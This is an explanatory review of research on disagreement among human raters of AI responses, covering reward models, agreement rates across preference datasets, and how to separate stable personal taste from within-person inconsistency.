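# How Far Human Preferences over AI Responses Diverge

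## What it means for preferences to be shared or contested

Human preferences over AI responses are people's judgments about which of several answers from an AI system is better. Companies that build chat assistants on large language models (programs that learn to write by predicting text) collect many of these judgments and train the assistants on them, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Public leaderboards use the same kind of judgment to rank models. People often disagree about the same answers for two reasons. Their preferences may consistently differ, as when one reader wants a short answer and another wants the full explanation. People are also inconsistent with themselves, and may choose differently a week later for no reason they could name. Developers deciding whether to adapt an assistant to each user need to know how much of the disagreement is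 stable, because adapting to a user can't capture choices the user wouldn't repeat.

### From judgments to a reward model

Each item of preference data includes a prompt (the question or request), a set of candidate responses, and the judgment of a rater, the paid or volunteer person who compares or scores the responses. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists projects in which raters ranked a group of responses, scored six or more responses from 1 to 5 before ranking them all, or picked the better of two. Some projects also ask how much better the preferred response is. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers mostly discard that detail and record only which response the rater preferred, even when the rater answered on an eight-point scale.

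Scores carry more information than choices because an analyst can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than making a choice, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

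Developers use these records to train a reward model, a model that scores responses as raters would. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1.66 gives 84%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Even a single person's choices may not fit the formula, because no set of scores can reproduce a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

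The formula has no term for who was choosing. Developers usually fit a pooled model, which learns from all raters' preferences together with no information about who gave them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that such a model fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and others on every individual vote. Both kinds favored one response about as firmly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. An assistant trained with such a model learns to give one side's preferred answer with full confidence.

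The pooled score can also misstate the average opinion. Suppose 70% of people put A one point above B on the Bradley–Terry scale, while 30% put B three points above A. B is then ahead by 0.2 points on average, but A wins about 53% of the comparisons, because people who strongly prefer B can do little more than vote for it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that one comparison per person cannot recover the average, however many people take part. Its analysis, like the example, assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which is a strong assumption and perhaps the weakest part of any claim about average preference.

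### The four parts of a rating

To say how much of preference is shared, one has to split a rating into parts:

rating = shared component + leniency + personal component + within-person inconsistency

The shared component is the part of a response's appeal that is the same for all raters. Leniency is a rater's general tendency to score high or low, whatever the response. The personal component is how a rater consistently departs from the shared component on particular responses. Within-person inconsistency is the change in a rater's judgment when they judge the same response again.

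Suppose a short answer has a shared component of 60 points and a long answer has one of 55. A generous rater adds 20 points to everything, and likes detail enough to add another 10 to the long answer, so this rater's settled scores are 80 and 85. On an inattentive afternoon, the rater might give 78 and 86 instead. The 20 points of generosity cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, because they are in both. The long answer's remaining 8-point lead combines the differences in shared appeal (5 points in favor of the short answer), personal taste (10 in favor of the long one) and the afternoon's noise (3 more in favor of the long one). The rater picks the long answer, and a strict rater with the same tastes and lapses would pick it too.

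A rater's leniency drops out when they compare responses, because it raises both scores equally and the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between them. Comparisons therefore cannot show the absolute level of the scores, so Aiyer and Shao measure every AI model relative to a fixed reference model. This loses some information, since a choice between two responses does not show whether the rater thought both were terrible. It also hides any personal reaction that affects both responses equally, such as a dislike of everything a chatbot writes about religion.

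The closest published version of this split is in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which models human labeling in general. In this model, the label a person believes is right equals a shared interpretation plus a stable deviation specific to that person and item. The label the person actually gives also reflects their general tendencies and passing influences such as fatigue. A separate term accounts for items that are ambiguous to everyone. The approach comes from psychometrics, where a test's reliability is the proportion of variance in observed scores that is due to true differences.

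Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made similar distinctions in their work on professional judgment, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies to cancer treatment. Some oncologists consistently outline larger target volumes than others (level noise), some differ only on particular kinds of tumor (pattern noise), and any oncologist's outlines may vary with fatigue or time pressure (occasion noise). All three count as error because the aim is to treat the right tissue. A birthday poem has no right answer, and the equivalent of pattern noise, differences in which poems people prefer, may be what a developer wants to learn.

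The same person can rate the same response very differently at different times. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one participant in the PRISM data who scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores are unlikely to reflect three considered opinions.

### Why 73% agreement can mean two different things

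Pairwise agreement is how often two raters choose the same response from the same pair. It is the most natural measure of how far preferences are shared, but on its own it cannot separate differences in personal taste from inconsistent rating.

If every rater picks response A over response B with probability 0.84, two raters make the same choice with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The probability is also 73% if 84% of people always pick A and 16% always pick B, because two people drawn at random then agree only when they come from the same group.

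A pooled model predicts A every time and is right 84% of the time in both worlds. A personalized model, which uses each rater's tendencies, does no better in the first world, since everybody has the same tendency and the remaining 16% is chance. In the second world it can reach 100%, because it predicts B for exactly the people who always pick B.

These are the extremes, and other arrangements produce the same 73%. The table adds two of them.

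| What people do when they see the pair | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the same choice | Best pooled accuracy | Best personalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.84 | 73% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| 84% always pick A, 16% always pick B | 73% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 68% always pick A, 32% have no preference and pick at random | 73% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 80% pick A with probability 0.95, 20% with probability 0.40 | 73% | 83% | 84% | 88% |

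In the third case, people differ in a stable way, since some firmly prefer A and others have no preference. Personalization still does not improve accuracy, because A is the best guess for those with a firm preference and no guess beats a coin flip for the others. In the fourth case, people repeat their choices about as often as in the third, but personalization raises accuracy by four points because a fifth of them lean towards B.

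The best pooled accuracy on a pair is the share of all choices that go to the more popular response. The best personalized accuracy is the average, over people, of how often each person picks their own favorite. These differ only if some people stably favor the less popular response, that is, if the prompt is contested. The personal component therefore limits how much personalization can add, and within-person inconsistency keeps even a perfect personalized model below 100%. Actual systems will fall short of this limit because they have to infer a person's preferences from that person's other choices, which may not predict their choice on this pair well.

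*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a more general version of the point. When each choice comes from an anonymous rater who answers once and must pick a side, the data determine only the average preference on a pair. The persistent part of the disagreement can lie anywhere from zero up to a maximum set by that average, and no statistical test on such data can reliably tell the possibilities apart, however many raters there are. Asking the same raters again does help, because the persistent part, which the paper defines as a variance, is twice the difference between how often different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. Letting raters say that they have no preference also helps, since in the third case of the table 32% would presumably do so and nobody would pick B.

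Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, and their result about repeated judgments assumes that, given a rater's stable tendencies, the second judgment doesn't depend on the first. A rater who remembers the earlier answer and sticks to it will look more consistent than they are.

Even a well-measured personal component may reflect how raters interpret the question rather than their values or tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters asked to choose the more "helpful" response, when one takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each rater may be consistent, so repeating questions would not expose the problem. A model fitted to each rater would predict their choices well, but it would have partly learned how that person read the instructions. Rewriting the question is the better remedy in such a case.

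### What a study would need

An ideal study would have several raters for each response, repeated judgments by the same rater, and responses that differ in ways people care about. Any particular dataset may lack one or more of these.

Without several raters per response, it is unclear whether an unusual score reflects the response or the rater. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that have several raters, MultiPref with four for every pair and HelpSteer2 with three to five. But in PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them seldom judged the same response.

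Repeated judgments are scarcer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. The public leaderboard Arena had gathered 240,000 votes by January 2024, but Aiyer and Shao point out that these came from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average. Studies that do collect repeated judgments tend to be small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ten people are too few to support a general estimate, but the result suggests that inconsistency is not a marginal problem.

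How much preferences appear to diverge depends as much on the choice of responses as on the choice of people. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, both candidate responses came from the same AI model, and Kirk and colleagues report that participants scored them more similarly than responses from different models. Two people with opposite views on length or tone cannot show it by choosing between responses that are equally long and polite. They will choose more or less at random, so a low estimate of the personal component may mean only that the responses were too similar.

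## How often raters of the same responses disagree, and why

In most reported results, two people who judge the same pair of AI responses agree about 60% to 77% of the time. The rates vary partly with what researchers counted as agreement and partly with how close the responses were.

### Agreement in early training data

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on rankings from about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI had screened these contractors and given them detailed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

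OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the group left out, so most of what they learned applied to other people too. This is weak evidence about individual taste, though, because a model trained on pooled choices has little chance to learn one rater's preferences.

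*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, 63%, for Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, but it measures how often the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who rated the responses. The figure comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. It also dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so the dataset contains fewer close calls than the crowdworkers faced.

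In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that used language models to simulate human raters, one human rater matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. This figure can overstate how often two raters agree, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's judgment. If the raters are interchangeable, the pairwise rate is between 62% and 66%. The researchers also kept only 16 of 34 crowdworkers, those who agreed with the researchers' own answers on more than 70% of a 25-question test. *HREF* (2024), which compared each rater with the other three who rated the same item, reports a similar rate of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

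A reward model can agree with the majority of human raters more often than an individual rater does. In *AlpacaFarm*, GPT-4 with one particular prompt matched the human majority 68% of the time, slightly more often than a human rater did. An individual rater's choices reflect personal tastes and lapses, which a model can avoid by always predicting the common view.

Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked and the number of responses they choose from. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers in one early project agreed with each other on about 60% of choices among four responses, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their paid raters 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that raters agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% for helpfulness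 and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. To give one overall preference, each rater has to decide how much risk to accept in a helpful answer, and raters may differ on that even when they largely agree about helpfulness and safety.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

A single agreement rate doesn't show whether raters disagree mildly or strongly. Zhang and colleagues could examine this because their two datasets record each rater's judgment, with some indication of how strong the preference was.

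MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters, from a pool of 189 recruited through Prolific, compared each pair and judged one response significantly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with judgments from roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers. Three to five of them rated each pair by scoring each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, rather than choosing between the responses directly. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

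Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Their analysis included the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

A stricter rule counts a pair as diverging only if at least one rater clearly favored one response and at least one clearly favored the other. Under this rule, the share of diverging pairs falls to 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, although MultiPref had more disagreement under the looser rule. The order probably reverses because a MultiPref rater with a faint preference could choose "slightly better", whereas a HelpSteer2 rater with the same preference might give both responses a 4, which counts as a tie.

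The number of raters also changes the result. If every rater picks response A with probability 0.84, three raters will split 40% of the time, four raters 50%, five raters 58% and twenty-five raters 99%. A dataset can therefore appear more divided only because more people looked at each pair. Pairwise agreement would average 73% in all four cases, so it does not have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was fairly low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

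### Why close responses divide people with the same tastes

Raters with the same preferences can still disagree. If their choices vary only as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, how often they disagree depends entirely on the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Gap between the scores | Raters who pick the better response | Pairwise agreement | Chance that four raters split |
|---|---|---|---|
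| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 83% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 18% |

Even with no personal component in their ratings, four raters would disagree on pairs with a gap of 2 about as often as MultiPref's raters did under the loose rule. The comparison is rough because MultiPref allowed ties and the rule excluded pairs with only slight preferences, but it shows that a divergence rate of 39% is not by itself evidence of differing tastes. Raters may diverge on a pair because the prompt is contested or because the two responses are hard to tell apart.

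In Anthropic's early data, a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted crowdworkers' choices more accurately as the gap between its scores for the two responses grew, and its accuracy closely matched the formula's predictions. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. The researchers suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data had few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. If so, raters could agree less as assistants improve, even if their tastes stay the same.

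A pooled model may give two responses similar scores because raters don't care which one they get, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The stricter rule is meant to find the second kind of pair, but random variation can satisfy it too. If every rater's scores for both responses averaged 3, with a standard deviation of one point, four raters would include a significant preference in each direction on about 19% of pairs. The actual figure in HelpSteer2 is 15%. Noise probably doesn't explain all of that, because many of the dataset's pairs were presumably less evenly matched and one point of noise may be too much. How much it explains depends on how consistently each person scores, which neither dataset measured.

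### What raters disagree about

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and defined ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

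| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
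| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, two responses addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One used 356 words to go through the factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Someone who wants help deciding might prefer the long answer, while someone who wants a quick opinion might be annoyed by both.

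Raters sometimes disagree because a prompt is underspecified and the two responses answer different readings of it. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software). In one response, the model introduced itself as a server and listed its virtues. In the other, it displayed a command line and waited for input. The user presumably knew which they wanted, but the raters had to guess. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that OpenAI asked its raters to infer what users intended and that they may have inferred wrongly. Some disagreement in these datasets would therefore disappear if people judged answers to their own questions.

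Refusals divided MultiPref's raters far more than HelpSteer2's. When a prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other listed some ways. More often, both responses refused, and the raters disagreed about how to refuse. For example, one prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everybody, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and corrected the premise. HelpSteer2's labeled pairs contained no such cases, so the proportion of disagreements that involve safety probably depends more on a dataset's prompts than on its raters.

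Raters who want the same thing may still disagree about a response that contains an error, because some of them miss it. One HelpSteer2 prompt was a request for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain group of integers, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who liked that answer had probably missed the mistake. A reward model that adapted to this rater would learn to score wrong answers about mathematics highly for them.

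Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that factors such as complexity, length and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of it. Their examples make this plausible, but their labels cannot establish it. They labeled only pairs on which raters diverged, so we can't tell whether differences in length or format were less common on pairs where raters agreed. Even when two responses visibly differ, that difference may not be why raters disagreed. A rater torn between a long answer and a short one might also choose differently on another day.

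The categories are still useful because developers may need to handle each one differently. Adapting to the user makes sense for disagreements about length, format or poetry. An ambiguous request may only need a clarifying question, and errors need fact-checking. Whether a model should refuse is partly a policy decision that developers may not want to leave to each user's taste.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

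Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were as decisive on pairs of responses that divided people as on other pairs. They also tested whether a model's scores could identify these divided pairs. A model that can detect them should give the two responses in each pair similar scores.

AUROC measures how well a method identifies response pairs that divide raters. It is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without significant divergence, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual vote did not help.

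These results are some evidence that strongly divided pairs are not just close calls. The reward models' predictions were less lopsided for real ties. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when the raters agreed on a preference, and 66% when most of them called the pair a tie. Its predictions for strongly divided pairs were closer to those for clear preferences than to those for ties. But the model predicted individual choices correctly only 66% of the time, so its scores are a rough guide to how close two responses are.

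Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the mean and variance of each response's score. A difference between two responses of less than 0.5 points counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted probability of each answer to the proportion of raters who gave it. This method raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted choices as accurately as before. A version that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

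A developer could use a model that predicts the variance in ratings to flag responses likely to divide people. The predicted variance would not show whether to personalize those responses, because it combines lasting differences between raters with each rater's own inconsistency.

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better, because this is cheaper than asking people. These judges also often pick a winner when human raters disagree. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs where raters agreed (64.6%).

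When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to score responses to real user requests. Of the 50 prompts their own model rated most divisive, 21 set compliance against refusal, and WildBench's judge favored compliance every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge scored that response lower in five. A developer who trusts the benchmark would conclude that asking for clarification is a mistake, although people disagree about that.

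### Twenty-five judgments of the same response

Four judgments give only a rough idea of how opinion divides. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 for each item, using 50 open-ended prompts that came from real chatbot conversations and had no single correct answer. For each prompt, raters scored 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, which produced 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons.

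With 25 scores, one can distinguish a response that everybody rates 3 from one with the same average that half the raters love and half hate. Jiang and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all raters give the same label and highest when they use every label equally. Entropy was mostly high, and on some pairs raters divided almost evenly among all the available answers.

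Entropy can exaggerate disagreement about which response is better, because it also reflects differences in how strongly raters prefer the same response. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half weakly prefer A, the entropy is the same as if half chose A and half chose B. Each item's spread also includes noise in individual judgments, because each rater judged the item only once.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the raters' average scores with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. The models' scores matched the raters' less closely for responses of similar quality and for responses that divided the raters. The researchers attribute this to training on examples with clearer differences and higher agreement.

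The correlations would weaken somewhat even if the models judged every response equally well. Removing unusually good and bad responses leaves smaller differences to detect, while the measurement errors stay the same. Responses with widely spread scores also tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and those averages are less certain. When 25 people's scores are spread evenly over a five-point scale, their average has a standard error of about 0.28 points, so averages of 3.0 and 3.2 are hard to tell apart. The lower correlations may partly reflect uncertainty about the human averages.

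*Artificial Hivemind* also found that different AI models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. If the responses being rated were very alike, many of the disagreements among raters could be close calls. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the evidence for this similarity, mainly because Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline, although answers to the same prompt naturally resemble one another. It leaves open whether the effect is real, and none of its three challenges concerns the human ratings.

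### Accepting more than one response

Raters who choose different responses may still find each other's choice acceptable, just as two people may pick different poems and be happy with either. To study this, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked raters in *Hidden Consensus* which responses they found acceptable, without making them choose a favorite.

Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. The prompts drew on Malaysian online discussions and covered sensitive subjects such as religion, language and government. Each prompt had three responses from different AI models, and participants could accept all, some or none. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two or more participants. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted a response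 with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

A system that keeps only one winner would discard the additional acceptable responses, which Chua and colleagues call a hidden consensus. On 41% of prompts, two or more responses tied for the most approvals, so the choice of winner was arbitrary.

But the 79% mostly follows from how readily participants accepted responses in general. They accepted 625 of the 963 they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses that a majority accepted. Independent draws would also give 18% of prompts two or more unanimously accepted responses, close to the actual 21.5%. The study is therefore better evidence that participants accepted responses readily than that they agreed about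 particular ones.

Participants did not have to choose a favorite, so the study cannot directly show how often people accept an answer they would not have picked. It suggests they often do, because participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, even on subjects likely to divide them. If people accept another person's favorite about as often as any other response, they would accept it roughly two thirds of the time. An assistant that gave everyone the most popular answer would then satisfy many of those who preferred a different one, and personalization would matter most to the third who would not accept it.

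## How consistent one person's ratings are

Having people rate the same responses twice shows how much of the disagreement between them is lasting. Psychologists have used this method for twenty years to study taste in faces and paintings, but researchers have rarely used it on AI responses. The most striking published figures on inconsistent raters of AI responses mostly measure something other than how consistent one person's ratings are.

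### Separating taste from inconsistency

Suppose a group of raters score the same 100 responses, then score them all again a month later. Each rater's first scores correlate with their second scores at 0.75 on average. The scores of two different raters correlate at 0.45.

Two raters' scores correlate only because of the shared component, which therefore accounts for 45% of the variance. One rater's two sets of scores correlate because of both the shared and personal components, which together account for 75%. The personal component therefore accounts for 30%, and within-person inconsistency accounts for the remaining 25%. Of the stable variance, 40% (30/75) is personal. Leniency does not affect correlations or comparisons.

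The two correlations also limit what a model can predict. A perfect pooled model would explain 45% of the variance in one rater's scores, and a perfect personalized model would explain 75%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that two sets of scores favor the same response in a random pair is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets. Two raters would then agree on 65% of pairs, and one rater would repeat 77% of their choices. The perfect models' scores would correlate with a rater's at 0.67 and 0.87 (the square roots of 0.45 and 0.75), so the pooled model would predict 73% of choices and the personalized model 83%. Personalization could therefore gain up to ten points.

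Raters may repeat their scores from memory if the two rounds are close together. Over a longer gap, their tastes may change, and that change will look like inconsistency.

Memory may be the smaller problem. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses. Researchers presented the rejected response as the person's choice four times to each participant, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of the swaps. People who lose track of a choice so quickly are unlikely to repeat it from memory weeks later. But the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently on a second try, and some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

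### Private and shared taste in faces and art

Experts on facial attractiveness used to report that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) argued that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the raters' average scores are. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even when individuals agree little. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.20, alpha is 0.71 for 10 raters and 0.92 for 48.

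*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* gives an example in which people rated the beauty of a set of images. The average scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while the scores of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average. Average ratings of AI responses could be just as reliable and still describe most individuals poorly.

Hönekopp instead had people rate the faces twice and calculated the personal share of the stable variance, which he called the beholder index. It would be 0.40 in the example above. A second version of the index counts leniency as taste, so it is higher. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that about half of the stable variance in his face ratings was shared, and found that people's preferences in voices are highly individual too.

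*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method to compare faces with abstract paintings. Ninety-five women rated 100 men's faces and 100 paintings on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Half rated them by their own taste, and the other half by what they thought other people would like. The table gives results for the women who followed their own taste, along with two judgments of faces from *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. It leaves out leniency, and the last row adds to 101% because of rounding.

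| What people rated | Shared | Personal | Inconsistency | Personal share of stable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of faces | 79% | 8% | 13% | 9% |
| Attractiveness of faces | 50% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| Dominance of faces | 37% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Liking of abstract paintings | 19% | 55% | 27% | 74% |

People agreed much less about paintings than about which faces were attractive, but each person's own ratings were nearly as consistent for paintings as for faces. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from differences in taste. Agreement about which faces looked dominant was low because people often changed their own minds.

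Leder and colleagues report that Vessel and colleagues found a similar order in 2014, with raters agreeing less about artworks and architecture than about landscapes and faces. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* summarizes an earlier study by Vessel and Rubin, which found more agreement about real-world images than about abstract ones, although individuals had consistent preferences. Vessel and Rubin's explanation is that people find much the same meaning in a real scene but different meanings in an abstract image. By analogy, people might agree more about answers to factual questions than about poems, but testing this would require repeated ratings of both.

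The variety of the items also changes the result, even if nobody's taste changes. If the 100 responses in the worked example had been closer in quality, with half the spread in shared appeal, the shared variance would fall to a quarter. Two raters would then correlate at 0.17 instead of 0.45, and the personal share of stable variance would rise from 40% to 73%. Leder and colleagues mixed popular and unpopular images to avoid overstating private taste in this way. A study that compares answers from several equally good AI models will make taste look more personal than one that includes bad answers, unless the answers are also alike in style.

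The personal share of ratings also depends on the instructions. For faces, it was 27% among the women who rated what others would like and 36% among those who followed their own taste. For paintings the gap was smaller, 68% against 74%, probably because the women had little idea what other people like in abstract art. Asking raters to imagine what a typical user wants could likewise hide some of their own preferences.

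### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets not designed to measure it. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical prompts having a similarity of 1. They paired each rater's prompts when the similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms, and counted a conflict if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

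The median rater's scores conflicted on 56.4% of matched pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is normal among raters, not limited to a careless few.

The PRISM figure does not support this conclusion, because the researchers matched ratings by prompt, although participants were scoring responses. Someone who scores two competing answers to the same question 80 and 60 has expressed a preference, but this method counts the difference as a conflict. Of the 136 conflicts that the researchers examined more closely, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses.

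It is also unclear which pairs the 56.4% describes. The paper's main results list 683 matched pairs, of which 136, or 19.9%, conflict. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% conflict. The median and the reported average gap of 23.7 points both seem to come from the larger set. For the 683 pairs to produce that average gap, the conflicting fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

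The 65 conflicts over identical responses are evidence of inconsistency, but the researchers do not report how many identical responses received similar scores. At least 71 of the 683 pairs had different responses, so at most 612 had identical ones. The conflict rate for identical responses is therefore at least about 11%, and could be much higher.

In 44 of the 65 conflicts, the response also came from the same AI model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of these cases. For example, one person gave 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. One participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases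 suggested confusion or inattention, and one suggested a genuine but unsettled view.

These 44 cases are a poor guide to ratings in general. People seldom type the same prompt twice and get the same answer unless the exchange is trivial, and 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks or similar pleasantries. The prompt and response matched in each case, but the other answers shown alongside may have differed, and a plain "Hi there!" might deserve a higher score next to a bad answer than next to a good one.

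PluriHarms avoids the problem of different responses because its raters scored prompts. But its 673 comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. One such pair was about how to win children's trust online, with children under 12 in one prompt and teenagers in the other. A rater who scored these two prompts 20 points apart was arguably right to do so.

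The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of comparisons, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. If every score varied at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the same share of comparisons (29%) would differ by more than 15 points, but only 3% would differ by more than 30. Most raters were therefore fairly steady, and a minority of judgments changed drastically.

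Some of those changes were responses to wording. Two differently worded prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Random lapses by 91 raters would mostly cancel out, so many raters must have found the first wording more alarming. This makes it harder to judge the underlying request from the scores, but the difference is partly a shared reaction rather than inconsistency by individual raters.

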